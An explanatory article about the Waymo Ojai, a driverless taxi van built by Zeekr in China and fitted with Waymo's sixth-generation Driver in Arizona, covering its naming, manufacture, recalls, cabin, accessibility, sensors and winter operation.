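# The Waymo Ojai: a driverless taxi van built with Zeekr

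## What did Waymo show at CES in January 2026, and what led up to it?

The Waymo Ojai is an electric minivan used as a driverless taxi. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds it in Ningbo and ships it to the United States, where Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, installs the sensors, computer and software that drive it. Waymo gave the van its current name in January 2026 at CES, the consumer-electronics trade show in Las Vegas. It opened the van to a limited group of riders in late May and to all its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in August. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) put the commercial fleet at about 300 vans by then.

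### A new name for a van already on the road

Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi") is a small town in the mountains above Los Angeles, known for art and wellness. A Waymo representative told the technology site TechCrunch that a van might greet its passenger with "Oh, hi" and the passenger's name. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026) relayed the plan and called it "a bit endearing, and a bit weird".

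Until then the van was called the Zeekr RT. Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli said the company changed the name because American consumers are not especially familiar with the Zeekr brand (George, 2026, *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*). By May, when the first public riders were about to board, Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) gave a more poetic explanation, that the van resembles its namesake and is "an oasis on wheels".

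Some publications doubted Bonelli's reason for the new name. CleanTechnica suspected that Waymo would rather link itself to a pleasant Californian town than to a Chinese manufacturer. Washington Free Beacon's *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*, written from the political right, presented the change as an attempt to hide the Chinese manufacturer. These explanations are hard to separate because a brand can be both unfamiliar and politically awkward. If Waymo wanted to hide Zeekr's role, it did so poorly, since Bonelli told George that same week that Zeekr makes the vans in China and that Waymo imports them.

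The van on display had a steering wheel, which CleanTechnica attributed to US regulations. It also had 13 cameras, six radars, four lidars (which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and microphones for outside sounds. Waymo (2024) had published the same camera, radar and lidar counts in August 2024. Waymo was then testing the van in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Las Vegas, according to *Waymo Unveils Updated 'Ojai' Robotaxi Minivan Built In Collaboration With Zeekr* (Shaikh, 2026). One of George's colleagues had also been seeing the vans around San Diego since November.

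At CES 2026, Waymo largely renamed a vehicle that Zeekr had presented at the same trade show a year earlier. Geo News' *CES 2026 highlights* (2026) used the word "rebranded", which is about right. The new information was mostly about Waymo's plans to expand. Bonelli said the company operated in five cities and wanted to enter more than 20 others that year, and that "we will need all the vehicles we can get deployed". Bonelli would not say which cities would get the Ojai first.

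### Waymo, Zeekr and Geely

Waymo began as a Google self-driving project in 2009 and became a separate Alphabet company in 2016. When the van was renamed, Waymo led the American robotaxi business by a wide margin, with more than 14 million paid rides during 2025 by Shaikh's count. It develops the driving system and runs Waymo One, a taxi service people use through an app, but it does not manufacture the cars.

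Zeekr is the premium electric brand of Geely, a large Chinese automotive group based in Hangzhou. Caixin's *Chinese Automaker Chosen for Waymo's Self-Driving Car Fleet* (2021) noted that Zeekr had delivered its first car only that October, two months before the companies announced their agreement. Geely was more established, with a majority stake in the Swedish carmaker Volvo and an engineering centre in Gothenburg, Volvo's home city. Engineers at that centre designed the van, which is why Waymo mentioned Sweden far more than China in its early announcements.

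Geely's *Waymo and Zeekr to collaborate on all-electric, fully autonomous ride-hailing vehicle* (2021) set out a plan in which Zeekr would design and develop the vehicle and Waymo would install its own driving system after delivery. Waymo has since said that the van leaves the assembly line with no Zeekr software or sensors, according to Dnistran's *A Zeekr May Be Your Next Waymo Taxi In The U.S* (2024). That claim is important to the legal argument over Chinese vehicles.

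### The Waymo Driver and Level 4

Waymo calls the system that replaces a human driver the Waymo Driver. It consists of sensors, a computer that processes their data, and software that decides how to steer, brake and accelerate. Waymo can fit one generation of the Driver to several kinds of vehicle. The fifth generation runs on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric crossover that has carried most of Waymo's passengers. The sixth runs on the Ojai, and Waymo is also fitting it to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, a consumer electric car. Waymo (2026) described the sixth generation as meant for "multiple vehicle platforms". In press coverage, "Waymo's new robotaxi" may refer to a new Driver, a new van or both.

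Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its speed, but a human has to watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system never needs a human to take over, as long as it operates within limits the developer has set in advance. If something goes wrong, it has to bring the vehicle to a reasonably safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can do the same without those limits.

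Those limits make up the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and conditions in which the system may drive. A domain might cover certain districts of Phoenix at any hour, in dry weather or rain, but exclude snow. A taxi that can drive itself there but not in a Denver blizzard is still a Level 4 vehicle. For a taxi company, the size of the domain matters at least as much as the level, because it determines how many people can get a ride and on how many days of the year. Much of the case for the sixth-generation Driver rests on a larger domain. In 2024 Waymo wrote about keeping the sensors clear in freezing temperatures, and by 2026 it was writing about going into places with extreme winter weather.

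### Adapting a car, or ordering one

Waymo has gone back and forth on what sort of vehicle to use for its Driver. In 2017 it retired its own small test car, the Firefly, saying that mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology "to more people, more quickly" (Fortune, 2017). It planned to use the Chrysler Pacifica, a hybrid family minivan. Waymo had already shown the first of 100 Pacificas that it was adapting with Fiat Chrysler (Waymo, 2016), and by the time it retired the Firefly, the planned initial fleet was 600. Its next vehicle, the I-PACE, was also a mass-produced model.

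Buying an existing car model and adding sensors has several advantages for a robotaxi company. The carmaker has already paid to develop the model, a factory is already building it, and it already meets federal safety standards. But the car is designed for a human driver, so its layout gives priority to a seat that no passenger may use. The supply also depends on private buyers, since the carmaker will stop making the model when they lose interest, even if the robotaxi company still wants it.

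A ride-hailing vehicle is designed around the passenger. For the Zeekr, Waymo (2021) listed a flat floor, a low step, more headroom and legroom, and no B-pillar, the post that normally stands between a car's front and rear doors. Removing the post and using sliding doors gives passengers a wide opening. These features are much more useful in a vehicle that strangers get in and out of all day, some of them with luggage or bad knees, than in a car for a commuter driving alone.

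"Designed for ride-hailing" applies mainly to the van's body and cabin. The parts underneath are fairly conventional, which is presumably a good part of the attraction for a company that wants thousands of these vans. The van sits on Zeekr's SEA-M platform, a variant of the architecture under Geely's ordinary electric cars. Zeekr counted Waymo as the platform's first customer and meant to sell SEA-M to other companies as well. electrive's *Waymo robotaxi Zeekr RT soon to go into series production* (2025) described the van as a version of the Zeekr Mix, a family minivan sold in China, that Waymo had customised. According to George, Zeekr makes the van only for Waymo, but it shares plenty of hardware with the brand's other models. Waymo still has to fit its equipment after delivery, much as it did with the Pacifica, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime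 Time* used the word "retrofitted".

### From the agreement to the name, 2021 to 2026

Waymo and Geely announced their agreement on December 28, 2021. Waymo wrote that riders would "one day" see an interior without a steering wheel or pedals, and gave no date for the van itself beyond "the years to come". The promised interior drew most of the attention, and Digital Trends described the coming vehicle as a minivan "filled entirely with passenger seats". However, the first vans would keep their steering wheels to comply with US federal standards, as EV Pulse reported alongside pictures of a person driving a prototype.

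Waymo and Zeekr showed a van with no steering wheel at a party in Los Angeles in November 2022. IoT World Today's *Waymo Unveils New Robotaxi* (2022) described a screen between the two front seats, room for three people behind them, and both companies' badges on the bodywork. The article called the van "capable of Level 4 self-driving", which was premature because the level applies to a driving system that has proved itself in a particular domain, and the companies had shown only a vehicle body. Twenty months later, humans were still driving all of Waymo's vans in San Francisco. Monika (2022), in *ZEEKR, Waymo’s cooperative self-driving BEV model debuts in U.S*, reported that Zeekr was preparing for volume production in 2024. Waymo set no date for carrying passengers.

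Meanwhile, Waymo was reducing its fleet to one model. In March 2023 it announced that the I-PACE would take over in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix from late April, and that it would retire the previous generation of the Driver. The Pacifica would be retired too, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless taxi fleet will soon be completely electric*. Waymo's *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* (2023) gave an environmental reason and a practical one, that a single model is easier to support while the company gets the Zeekr ready. The change also left the whole service dependent on one car, which Jaguar then stopped making. Dnistran pointed out in July 2024 that once Jaguar's stock ran out, Waymo would be unable to add I-PACEs or even replace damaged ones.

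By then the first Zeekr vans, "less than a handful" of them, had reached San Francisco. News of their arrival came out on July 23, 2024, the same day General Motors gave up on the Cruise Origin, a driverless minivan that its robotaxi subsidiary had planned to use. The Origin had no steering wheel or pedals, and GM blamed the resulting regulatory trouble, as well as cost. American safety standards were developed around cars with drivers, so a company that leaves out the controls has to win an exemption or wait for the rules to change. Waymo's van had a removable steering wheel, so the company could put it on the road under the existing rules and leave a cabin without one for later.

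The compromise left riders with one seat fewer, because nobody may sit behind the wheel. The 2022 prototype had room for five people, while Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes the van that went into service as a four-seater. That is a fairly large concession for a vehicle meant to do away with the driver's seat. Judging by the Origin, Waymo might have ended up with no vehicle at all if it had held out for a design without that seat.

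In August 2024 Waymo announced the sixth-generation Driver in a post that covered sensors, cost and weather but did not name Zeekr. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo debuts sixth-generation Driver autonomous driving system* (2024) reported that the system would power a fleet of Zeekr's electric vehicles. Waymo said the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions more in simulation, and that it expected to reach driverless operation in about half the time. Driverless operation began in February 2026, about eighteen months after the announcement.

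Accounts of when production began differ slightly. The first base vehicles, the vans Zeekr ships before Waymo adds its equipment, are usually dated to December 2024. But electrive reported in January 2025 that Zeekr planned to start series production that year, and Zeekr (2025) promised to begin delivering mass-produced vans to Waymo in 2025 for further testing. Most likely, Zeekr built a small first batch in December and regular production followed. Either way, Zeekr roughly kept to its 2022 schedule. About seventeen months passed between those first vans and the first public riders.

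Zeekr presented the van at CES in January 2025 as the Zeekr RT, a name it kept for one year. Electrive took "RT" to stand for "robotaxi". Zeekr's chief executive, Andy An, promoted the van as the world's first mass-produced vehicle purpose-built for autonomous driving.

When Waymo renamed the van the Ojai in January 2026, the company's paying passengers were still riding in Jaguar I-PACEs, and it had about 1,000 more on order. Dnistran's warning about supply was sound in principle but early. Bonelli said the Jaguars already in service had hundreds of thousands of miles left, and he expected Zeekrs and Hyundais to outnumber them only over time.

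## How is the van built, and what is it like to ride in?

An Ojai reaches the United States as a van that only a person can drive. It becomes a robotaxi in Mesa, Arizona, at a plant that Waymo opened with the car-parts company Magna.

### From Gothenburg to Ningbo

The engineering centre in Gothenburg, now called Zeekr Technology Europe, designed the van and was also responsible for making it legal in America. When tests found faults in early 2025, the centre's managers decided whether the van broke US rules and told Zeekr's American subsidiary the same day.

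Zeekr assembles the van in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. Customs and industry records list it under the code name CM1e, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026). InsideEVs reported that Zeekr provides the platform, body, battery and motors, but it buys other parts. In safety filings, Zeekr named Autoliv's Shanghai company as the maker of two airbags, Joyson as the maker of the sensor that weighs the front passenger, and a Continental plant in Wuhu as the source of the dashboard display. It gave China as the country for all of these suppliers, although Autoliv is a Swedish name and Continental a German one.

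The filings also settle when production began. Geely started building the van on December 16, 2024, made 30 by January 8, 2025, and then paused. One of the 30 arrived in the United States on January 27, and the other 29 stayed at the factory, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-066* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal agency that enforces vehicle safety standards.)

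According to US certification documents, the van has a 93-kilowatt-hour battery and a 200-kilowatt (268-horsepower) motor, which drives the rear wheels. Nothing mechanical has to run from the front of the van to the back, which makes it easier to build a flat passenger floor.

Some published figures conflict with these. InsideEVs wrote in January 2026 that the battery was believed to hold 76 kilowatt-hours, but that number may have been carried over from the related Zeekr Mix, whose standard battery is that size. The larger figure is more likely, because the Jaguar I-PACE already has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery and In Business Phoenix's *Phoenix Riders to Get Early Access to Waymo’s Newest Autonomous Vehicle* lists "increased battery capacity" among the Ojai's improvements.

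Sources disagree about the battery's voltage. InsideEVs and CleanTechnica both report 800 volts, while Waymo's guidance for emergency crews has listed 400. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same charging power, so the cables heat up less and the van can charge faster, leaving more time to carry paying passengers. The Mix uses 800 volts, so this could be another figure borrowed from that car, or Zeekr could have changed the battery after the first vans. Emergency crews most need a correct number, which is a reason to take the 400-volt figure seriously for at least some of the fleet.

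Neither company has published an official range. Zeekr advertises 550 to 702 kilometres for the Mix, but those figures come from a Chinese test cycle that gives much higher results than American tests, and the Mix does not have to power Waymo's sensors and computer. Range matters for a taxi because it makes trips all day, and each stop to charge takes it off the road. InsideEVs argued that range matters less for a taxi because most trips are short, but that is true only of a single trip.

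Without a central pillar, the Mix has an entrance 1.48 metres wide when its front and rear doors are open. In most cars that pillar helps protect people in a side impact, so Zeekr compensates by reinforcing the Mix's doors with ultra-high-strength steel. The Ojai has the same pillarless layout, and in a federal side-impact test in December 2024 it stayed within the injury limits, although one of its airbags did not open properly.

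### Through Los Angeles to Mesa

The vans enter the country through the Port of Los Angeles. ImportGenius, which tracks shipping records, analysed cargo documents for Forbes and counted more than 3,200 base vehicles imported since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). The true total may be higher, because ImportGenius counted only documents that named Zeekr or the model. Waymo has not confirmed the number, and the customs records do not list it as the recipient, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van.

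By early August, Waymo had imported about ten vans for every one in service. CleanTechnica reported that about 500 of them were at a Waymo facility in Arizona that month. Some delay is normal because each van has to be equipped and checked, and California did not approve the Ojai for paid driverless rides until August 14. Waymo may also have been stocking up before federal restrictions on Chinese vehicles tighten. It is impossible to tell from the shipping figures how much each factor contributed.

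The vans receive the sensors and computer of the Waymo Driver, which Waymo designs and assembles in the United States, at a plant in Mesa. The plant covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres), according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Its first big job was to convert more than 2,000 Jaguars, and Waymo planned to start on the Zeekr vans before the end of 2025.

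After the equipment is installed, staff have to validate the whole system before the vehicle can carry anyone. Waymo says it has shortened this work enough that a car for the Phoenix fleet can drive itself out of the plant and pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes later, and a car for another city can start within hours of reaching its depot. Waymo made these claims in May 2025, when the plant was producing Jaguars, so they describe the process more than the Ojai.

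At full capacity, the plant is supposed to produce tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Waymo gave no date for reaching that level and was still "meaningfully scaling" towards it in May 2026. The figure covers every model the plant handles, starting with the Ojai and followed by the Hyundai Ioniq 5, as Electrek reported. The shipments are a better guide to the actual pace. If 2,600 vans arrived in a little over seven months, Zeekr was sending roughly 4,300 a year, well short of even 20,000.

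### Why a driverless van has a steering wheel

Many countries require government approval before a car model can be sold, but the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the manufacturer tests its vehicles and certifies that each one complies. The agency can also buy and test vehicles and open investigations. A manufacturer that finds that a vehicle does not comply must tell NHTSA within five working days and then fix the fault at no cost to the owner.

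Some of these standards specify what a driver must be able to see, reach or operate, and a van without pedals or a steering wheel cannot meet those requirements as written. Its manufacturer would need an exemption, which is temporary permission from NHTSA to sell vehicles that do not meet a particular standard. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

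Such an exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. Members of Congress have revived the idea several times since.

The limit alone explains much of Waymo's choice to keep the steering wheel. More than 2,600 vans arrived in about the first seven months of 2026, so a version without one would have used up the year's allowance by August. With the controls in place, Zeekr could certify the van like any other car and ship as many as Waymo wanted.

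The controls are also useful in service, because police officers sometimes need to move a stopped robotaxi. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a safety plan it sent to California's regulator, says Waymo staff can authorise officers to switch the vehicle to manual mode and drive it. Waymo's trained drivers also need a steering wheel when they test the system. Passengers must not touch the steering wheel or gear shift.

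### Four recalls of one van

In February 2025, during its first months as an American manufacturer, Zeekr reported four safety recalls, all for the same van. That van was the only one of the first 30 that had reached the United States. Zeekr promised the same repairs for the 29 still in China.

The most minor fault was in a warning light that must flash for at least 60 seconds if the tyre-pressure monitoring system fails. Zeekr's flashed for 57 or 58 seconds because the display took a moment to start. The owner's manual also lacked a required sentence. Zeekr's remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-063* (2025), was new software that flashes the light for 70 seconds and a leaflet for the manual. The van would operate with nobody in the driver's seat, but a manufacturer that certifies a vehicle with driver controls must still meet the rules written for drivers.

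The other three faults could have hurt passengers. In the side-impact test, the curtain airbag caught on the rear pillar's trim and did not fully cover the rear side window, so a passenger without a seat belt might have been thrown out in a crash. Zeekr added chutes to the pillars to fix this. A software bug in the front seat's weight sensor could switch off the passenger airbag, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-067* (2025), and Zeekr fixed it with an update.

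The last fault appeared in a frontal crash test at 40 kilometres an hour, with the van striking at an angle of 30 degrees. An unbelted dummy in the front passenger seat slid towards the windscreen pillar, and its head hit a part of the curtain airbag that was not meant to take the impact. The result exceeded the legal limit for Nij, a score that combines the forces that stretch, compress and bend the neck, though earlier tests had been within the limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-068* (2025) describes Zeekr's stopgap, a metal stop in the seat rail that cut the seat's travel from 300 millimetres to 50. Zeekr promised a permanent remedy later and said new vans would have either the stop or that remedy. A tall passenger in the front of an early Ojai may therefore have had very little room to adjust the seat.

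Zeekr found all of this through its own tests and those of an outside laboratory, IDIADA. On December 6, ten days before production started, it saw the curtain airbag catch. It ran the frontal test on January 9, the day after it finished the last of the 30 vans, so it built the first batch before it had finished checking the design. Its managers concluded on January 31 that the van did not comply, and NHTSA had the tyre-light report by February 6. Zeekr repaired the tyre-light fault on February 23, according to *Tpms warning light malfunction/fmvss 138*, a copy of the federal recall data.

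Nobody was hurt, and Zeekr promised to make the repairs before delivering the van. That is a reasonable result for a system that relies on manufacturers to report their own mistakes. These recalls are limited evidence about the Ojai as a taxi because they concern the base vehicle, not the equipment Waymo adds.

### Inside the cabin

The Ojai seats four passengers, one in the front and three in the back. It has more room for luggage than Waymo's other cars, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*. When the van arrives, a display on the roof shows two letters, normally the rider's initials, in a colour the rider can choose. The rider unlocks the van with the app or by walking up to it, then presses a button to open the sliding door. A chime plays, and the van greets the rider by first name.

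The van warns passengers getting out if it detects a cyclist or scooter approaching the door. Waymo uses the same warning in the Jaguar, where it probably matters more because a hinged door can swing into a cyclist's path. The van's doors slide, but a passenger can still step out in front of a cyclist.

Passengers use three screens to start the trip, change the music or temperature, call a support agent or ask the van to pull over. Waymo redesigned the screens in July 2026 so that each can show something different, depending on where passengers sit. A lone passenger in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two show the progress of the trip or what is playing. A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and hides nearly everything on it, as Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* explains.

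The same update added Gemini, Google's conversational AI assistant. According to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*, the Jaguars would not get it. Riders can press an icon and ask Gemini to set the air conditioning to 65 degrees Fahrenheit, find a coffee shop or explain a monument outside the window. It also answers questions about the journey and Waymo. Waymo still labels it a beta, or test version.

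Gemini can have the van pull over if a rider asks, but it has no other control over the van's movement or route and receives no live driving data. Riders who want to change their destination have to use the app or the screen. This separation is sensible because AI assistants misunderstand people and sometimes make things up. With these limits, a mistake by Gemini might lead a rider to choose a café that is closed, but it should not make the van take a wrong turn.

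Waymo says Gemini stays inactive until a rider starts it. Riders who never use Gemini can still appear on the cabin cameras, which Waymo may use to check that the van is clean, find lost property, help in an emergency and see whether passengers are following the rules.

Some of the cabin's features benefit Waymo more than riders. The interior is easier to clean and a modular design makes repairs quicker, according to In Business Phoenix. Easier cleaning matters in a driverless taxi because nobody is on board to wipe the seats between trips.

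### Can disabled passengers use it?

Waymo promotes the Ojai as accessible and lists braille in the cabin, screen reader compatibility, and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in or out. The publication In Business Phoenix also mentions grab bars. The low step and flat floor should also help people who have trouble climbing into a car or sliding across a seat.

However, many of the features that help blind riders are in the phone app and also work with the Jaguar. Waymo tests the app with the screen readers on Android phones and iPhones, which read the display aloud. A rider can make the waiting car chime or honk, and can follow walking directions that use vibration. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes a setting for fuller spoken announcements during the trip, which can include why the car is yielding. The Ojai itself adds mostly physical features: the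 braille, handles, step and doors.

A driverless taxi lets people who cannot drive travel alone, which helps explain why organisations of blind people have strongly supported Waymo. When Waymo asked California for permission to use the Ojai and to serve more of the state, its supporters included the National Federation of the Blind of California, LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the Foundation Fighting Blindness, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

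But their support is weak evidence about the cabin. They were backing a wider driverless service, and they wrote between January and May 2026, before the general public could ride in the van. Waymo also names LightHouse and the National Federation of the Blind among the groups it works with directly. That does not make their support insincere, but it cannot replace accounts from disabled people who use the Ojai regularly. Those riders could judge whether the braille is where a blind passenger would look for it, and whether the handle is in the right place for someone with weak legs.

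To ride in the Ojai, a wheelchair user almost certainly has to transfer to one of its seats. In its safety plan for the Jaguar and the Ojai, the only option Waymo describes for people who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle is a conventional van from a partner company, with a human driver. *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, a Waymo help page from before the Ojai's public launch, says this service is for people "who cannot ride in our fully-autonomous cars". Waymo does not state in either document that the Ojai has no ramp. But if passengers could roll aboard and secure a wheelchair, Waymo would surely have mentioned it in a plan that goes into detail about chimes and door buttons.

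A rider who can move from a wheelchair to a seat may still have trouble stowing the wheelchair, because the van has no driver to fold it and put it in the back. Waymo's support agents can use the van's cameras to guide a rider to it, and can keep it waiting while the rider gets in, but they cannot lift anything. Riders who need physical help can also book the partner's van where Waymo offers it.

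California requires Waymo's safety measures to be accessible to passengers with disabilities, and the Commission's staff approved the plan in August. In a March 2026 letter on accessible driverless vehicles, the City of San Diego (2026) went much further. It recommended that wheelchair-accessible vehicles make up at least ten percent of Waymo's local fleet and be available at all hours, with waits comparable to those for its other cars. The letter also called for ride options for passengers who need help boarding or securing a mobility device. The Commission has declined to give cities a veto over driverless taxi services, so San Diego had little power to insist. Waymo opened there in September with an all-Ojai driverless fleet.

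## How does the Ojai see the road, including in snow?

The Ojai's cameras, lidars and radars measure different things and fail in different conditions. Waymo therefore points them at overlapping parts of the street, so that one sensor can compensate when another works poorly.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps and headlights. Cameras are the only sensors on the van that can tell a red traffic light from a green one, and they are also the best at reading signs and at telling a child on the kerb from a bin. But a single image doesn't directly measure distance, so software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, from its movement between frames, or by comparing two cameras. Darkness hides detail, and a low sun or oncoming high beams can wash out part of the picture. A camera's dynamic range is the spread between the darkest and brightest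 details it can capture at once. Waymo says its cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at them.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their echoes. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the round trip to a car 300 metres away takes two microseconds. Together the echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots that shows the size and position of objects. Because the lidar supplies its own light, it works even in complete darkness. Raindrops, snowflakes and the spray behind a lorry also return echoes, so in heavy snow the point cloud fills with dots that are not obstacles, and less light reaches the real obstacles. Highly reflective road signs can also distort the dots around them. Waymo says it changed the sixth-generation lidar to reduce both problems.

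Most car radars use radio waves about four millimetres long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass through fog almost unhindered. Even heavy rain weakens them only slightly over the length of a city block. Radar also measures speed directly, because an object moving towards or away from the van shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect).

Radar's weakness is coarse detail. A four-millimetre wave from an antenna ten centimetres wide spreads over roughly two degrees. At 50 metres, the beam is about two metres wide, enough to blur a pedestrian into the parked car next to them. Waymo uses imaging radar, which produces a much finer picture than ordinary car radar. Waymo (2020) described the fifth-generation version as better at tracking objects that have stopped or are barely moving.

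The van also has microphones around its roof dome to detect sirens and railway crossings. A sound reaches the nearest microphone first, and the short delays before it reaches the others show its direction. Waymo says the system can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. This is plausible because sound, unlike laser light, bends around buildings.

### A pedestrian in heavy rain

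Suppose an Ojai is driving at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) on a wet street at night, and a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked delivery van 40 metres ahead. If the Ojai can slow by five metres a second every second, a reasonable guess for wet asphalt, it needs 18 metres to stop. If it starts braking after half a second, it travels another 7 metres first and stops 15 metres short of the person. If it starts after two seconds, it hits the person at about 15 miles an hour.

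The cameras have a poor view of the person because the wet road reflects headlights and shop signs, and drops in front of the lens blur the outline of the person's dark coat. Some of the lidar's pulses bounce off raindrops, but others reach the person and return from 40 metres away, forming a narrow upright cluster of dots where the road had been empty. The dark coat reflects little laser light, so the cluster may be sparse, and software that filters out rain might discard it.

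Radar can prevent that mistake. A solid echo from the same spot is good evidence that the dots are more than rain. The software then only has to use the camera image to tell whether the object is a person, which is much easier than finding a dark figure somewhere in a blurred image.

Radar has trouble with this scene too. It uses the Doppler effect to detect movement towards or away from the Ojai, but a person walking straight across the street hardly moves in either direction. Their echo therefore looks much like the one from the parked delivery van, and the Ojai has to rely mainly on lidar to tell the two apart. Before the person steps out, neither lidar nor a camera can detect them through the delivery van's metal sides.

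Overlapping sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each missed one pedestrian in 100, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. Heavy rain degrades cameras and lidar at the same time, so they would both miss the same pedestrian more often than that. Radar is valuable in bad weather mainly because rain affects it much less.

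### From 40 sensors to 23

| Sensor | Fifth generation (Jaguar I-PACE) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

The sixth generation has 17 fewer sensors than the fifth generation's 40, a reduction of 42.5 percent. Electrek gave the reduction as 42 percent and is the source for the fifth generation's 29 cameras. Waymo's August 2024 announcement listed only the new counts, but its other posts are consistent with Electrek's numbers. In 2020, Waymo described five lidars, one with an all-round view and four around the sides of the vehicle. In February 2026, it said the new system used less than half as many cameras. The older radar count is an inference, since Electrek's percentage is correct only if the fifth generation also had six radars.

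Sixteen of the 17 sensors that Waymo removed were cameras. Its main explanation is that each new camera captures more. The new imager has 17 megapixels, and Waymo says it would have needed more cameras to cover the same surroundings with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. If all 13 cameras use the new imager, together they record 221 million pixels at a time, about as many as 28 8-megapixel cameras. The fifth-generation system had 29 cameras, but Waymo has not published their resolution.

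More pixels cannot make up for a badly placed camera. Waymo gave the fifth generation "peripheral" cameras to look past parked cars and around a truck in front, and the truck would still block a sharper camera in the wrong place. Losing a camera also matters more on the Ojai, which has fewer of them. One blocked camera is about 8 percent of its set, compared with 3 percent of the Jaguar's.

Lidar and radar make up for part of that loss. Short-range lidars around the van overlap with the cameras and add accurate distances to their images, which matters when a cyclist or an opening car door is only centimetres from the van's path. Waymo has also moved more of the processing onto chips it designed, which replace several separate components. It says this improves the results and saves money.

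Waymo has published little that would let outsiders check whether the smaller sensor set works as well as the old one. It has given the sensor counts, the imager's resolution and a range of up to 500 metres. It also says the new cameras outperform the old ones, the lidar reaches farther, and the radar works better in rain and snow, but its announcements include no detection rates, false-alarm rates or side-by-side tests in the same storm. The 500-metre range may not be an advance, because Waymo said in 2020 that the fifth-generation cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs from more than 500 metres away.

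The claims are still believable, because camera chips and radar have improved a good deal since 2020 and Waymo would be taking a strange risk by putting worse sensors on the van it plans to use for most of its growth.

### Heaters, wipers and sprayers

Waymo (2022) listed four ways that weather interferes with a self-driving car. Wet roads create reflections, fog and rain alter the sensor data, dirt and ice cover the sensors, and slippery surfaces reduce grip. Better cameras and lidars can help with reflections and fog, but they help little when ice covers them. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* quoted a 2022 University of Minnesota report, which warned that a lidar could lose 99 percent of its data if thick ice formed on the lens and recommended heaters.

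Overlapping sensors offer less protection against freezing spray, because it can cover a camera and the lidar next to it at the same time. With no driver to stop and scrape off the ice, an Ojai has to clean its own sensors or go out of service.

Waymo was working on keeping its sensors clear well before the Ojai. Its *A fog blog* (2021) described water-repellent films, surfaces that direct the natural flow of air around the sensors, and wipers and air puffs. The Verge's *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that Waymo added stronger heaters for the sixth generation, along with tiny mechanical wipers that clear snow from the rooftop lidar. The van has about ten wipers, and those on the sensor housings are no more than 76 millimetres long.

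The evidence for sprayers is weaker. EVMagz mentioned them, citing a post by Sawyer Merritt, a technology influencer who had shared a video of a test vehicle. Sprayers would be useful, since a dry wiper tends to smear road salt and dead insects. Waymo can also adjust the cleaning equipment for colder places, so an Ojai in Denver may have slightly different fittings from one in Phoenix.

Heaters draw power from the van's battery in cold weather, when its range is already shorter. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) reported that Waymo spent part of last winter adjusting how it charges its cars in freezing temperatures.

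### Winter tests and winter service

Even with clean sensors, the Ojai needs more distance to stop on ice, where braking may slow a car by only one metre per second every second. At that rate, the Ojai in the earlier example would need 90 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, instead of 18. To stop within 18 metres, it would have to be travelling at about 13 miles an hour when it started braking.

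According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the Waymo Driver can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road. When it detects less grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and it shares information about road conditions with other Waymo cars in the city. Snow also hides signs and lane markings from the cameras. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that partly covered signs and markings could confuse a robotaxi without specific training, as SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* reported.

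By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That experience is useful but small by Waymo's standards, equal to at most about 0.05 percent of the nearly 200 million driverless miles it had reported by February 2026.

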